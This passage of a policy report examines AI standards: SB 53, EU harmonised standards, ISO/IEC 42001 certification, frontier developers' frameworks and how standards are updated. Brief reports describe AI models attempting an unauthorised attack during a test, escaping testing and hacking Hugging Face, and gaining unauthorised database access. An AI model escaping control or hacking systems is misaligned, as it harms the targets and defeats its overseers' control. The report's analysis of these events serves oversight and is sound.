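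Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes a stronger link, in which federal agencies could start formal standard-setting and then hold companies to the result. That would solve the problem of vague promises, but agencies would have to wait for the standards or write interim rules. Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

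### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives standards much more legal force than SB 53 does, but only if they are European harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A standard qualifies only if CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI, writes it at the European Commission's request and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC standard does not qualify just because ISO and IEC have published it, or even because CEN and CENELEC have adopted it.

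The European committees can build on an ISO/IEC text but do not have to copy it. For quality management, they decided to write a separate standard, EN 18286, rather than rely on ISO/IEC 42001. The Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks to accept. A company with a 42001 certificate will be able to reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate will not give it the presumption of conformity.

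European standards have also been late. In November 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) was still encouraging wider participation in preparing them. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. Other legislators who rely on an unfinished standard may also have to delay their laws.

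Those standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Sponsors of an ISO/IEC standard on frontier testing would therefore need to persuade the Commission to request a European version. They could also try to get the standard cited in the code at its next revision, which would probably be quicker.

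### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Customers can increase uptake without legislation. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes 861 responses from organisations that use standards. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and suppliers' requirements helped justify their everyday use. Small firms and European organisations dominated the sample, so the survey is weak evidence of why a frontier developer would adopt a standard.

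Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited 42001 certificate in November 2024, eleven months after the standard was published. AWS says it was the first major cloud provider to do so and that auditors found no problems when they returned a year later. The original certificate covered four services: one that gives customers access to AI models, a business assistant, a tool that extracts text from documents, and a speech transcription tool. Anthropic announced its own 42001 certificate in January 2025.

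ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditors, until July 2025. Before that, auditors had to rely on general rules for auditing management systems, so the technical scrutiny behind early certificates may have varied.

There is no good worldwide count of 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, but not for 42001. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites, nineteen years after its first edition. If 42001 follows the same path, thousands of companies that merely use AI will eventually hold certificates.

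Even a frontier developer's certificate provides little information about dangerous capabilities, because the auditor checks how the company manages AI, not what its models can do. Anthropic had held its certificate for about eighteen months when its model Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack during a British test. This does not prove that the audit was poor, but a customer would be wrong to treat the certificate as a safety rating.

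### Whether frontier developers changed their practice

OpenAI wrote its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. In it, the company describes its approach to safety as "informed by" standards including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

The framework does not say what either document changed. Its main safety tool is a set of capability tiers that OpenAI itself defined. In the highest tier for cyber offence, for example, a model with access to tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI weighs test results, expert opinion and other evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The framework does not cite an ISO/IEC standard for any of these tests.

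OpenAI also acknowledges the influence of Responsible Scaling Policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea in September 2023, three months before ISO and IEC published 42001. The practice therefore cannot have originated with the standard, though the standard may have influenced how OpenAI organises the work around it.

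SB 53 has had a clearer effect. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework uses almost the same figures. OpenAI says that its older Preparedness Framework may use different definitions, so the law seems to have changed at least what the company writes. It is harder to establish whether the law also changed which models OpenAI releases.

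OpenAI describes its use of security standards more concretely. It aligns its security programme with ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards, and lists certification to 27001 among its checks. An outsider could check whether that certificate had lapsed, and the Attorney General could act if OpenAI made a misleading claim about it. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI's approach was not "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters of a frontier testing standard should therefore include specific requirements that a company can promise to meet.

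Accidents may have more influence than standards or certificates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had originally opposed the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also report that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They want California to improve its capacity to check developers' claims, which would make the state an obvious user of an agreed testing method.

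None of this shows that an ISO/IEC standard has changed how a frontier developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or decides to release them. Better evidence may come from SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. If a company adds a test because SC 42 recommended it, it could say so in its justification. Researchers could then compare the company's model reports from before and after the change.

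### Adopting the words without the tests

Suppose a country outside the Network adopts a future SC 42 standard on evaluating safeguards, and its regulator follows every rule on setting objectives and reporting results. The regulator lacks access to the private tests that Network members use, so it chooses a public set of 300 harmful requests, which the developer has already trained its model to refuse. The model refuses 297 of them, and the regulator publishes a score of 99%. The regulator has complied with the standard but learned little about how the model would respond to a new request, or to the same request in the local language.

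A country that adopts the standard needs trained staff, computing power and suitable tests as well as the text. Laboratories in other fields check their competence by measuring identical samples and comparing results. If the Network opened its joint exercises to other countries, a testing laboratory that missed a known weakness would find out before it had to judge an unreleased model.

The price of standards also limits who can check how they are applied. ISO sells 42001, a text of about 50 pages, for around 200 Swiss francs. A frontier developer will hardly notice the cost, but a researcher who wants to compare ten related standards may have to pay more than a thousand francs. Journalists and small advocacy groups may never see what a company must do to earn a certificate.

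In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling does not make other ISO/IEC standards free. The governments behind the Common Criteria avoided this problem because they kept publishing their own version online for free. NIST's zero drafts will also remain free to read, but they may differ from the standards that SC 42 approves, so a reader could rely on a requirement that the committee had removed.

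### Keeping the standard current

The usual five-year review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028. That is probably soon enough for management procedures, but tests sometimes need updating sooner, as the UK institute's cyber ranges have shown.

National versions of a standard can remain out of date for years after a new edition is published. China issued its version of the 2009 edition of the Common Criteria standard in 2015, so its national text was out of date for about six years. Laws and contracts that cite a specific edition can also lag. During the changeover, two companies can truthfully claim to meet the same standard while following different requirements.

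| Way to update | Who decides | Effect on uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the whole standard | National bodies, by vote | One official text, but countries may use different editions for years |
| Keep a stable core and update the tests elsewhere | National institutes or consortia | The same procedure everywhere, but results from different tests may not be comparable |
| Keep a stable core and an official register of tests | An agency appointed by ISO or IEC | The same tests everywhere, if countries trust the agency |
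| Add national or regional profiles | Each government | Developers face different requirements in each market |

A standard with a stable core suits frontier AI best, and is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi proposed. The drawback is that an evaluator in London and another in Nairobi could both follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different tests.

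An official register would reduce that problem. ISO already uses one for currency codes. ISO 4217 sets the rules, and SIX, a Swiss financial services company, maintains the list, so adding a currency does not require a new edition of the standard. A similar body could list accepted AI tests, record each version and withdraw tests that had become too easy. For confidential tests, it could publish a description and version number without the questions.

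Choosing an AI test is far more contentious than assigning a three-letter code. The agency could affect which models passed an evaluation, so governments would want to know who appointed its experts and which companies paid them. If the Network controlled the register, non-members would have the same objection they have to an allied guideline. SC 42 could instead appoint experts from several regions and require them to publish their reasons for adding or removing each test.

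Evaluators will also need a way to compare old results with new ones. If a model scores 92% on one cyber test and its successor scores 41% on a harder replacement, evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone which model is more capable. Running both tests on both models would help, but it would make each change of test more expensive. SC 42 could require this only when a legal threshold relies on the test, and leave it optional otherwise.
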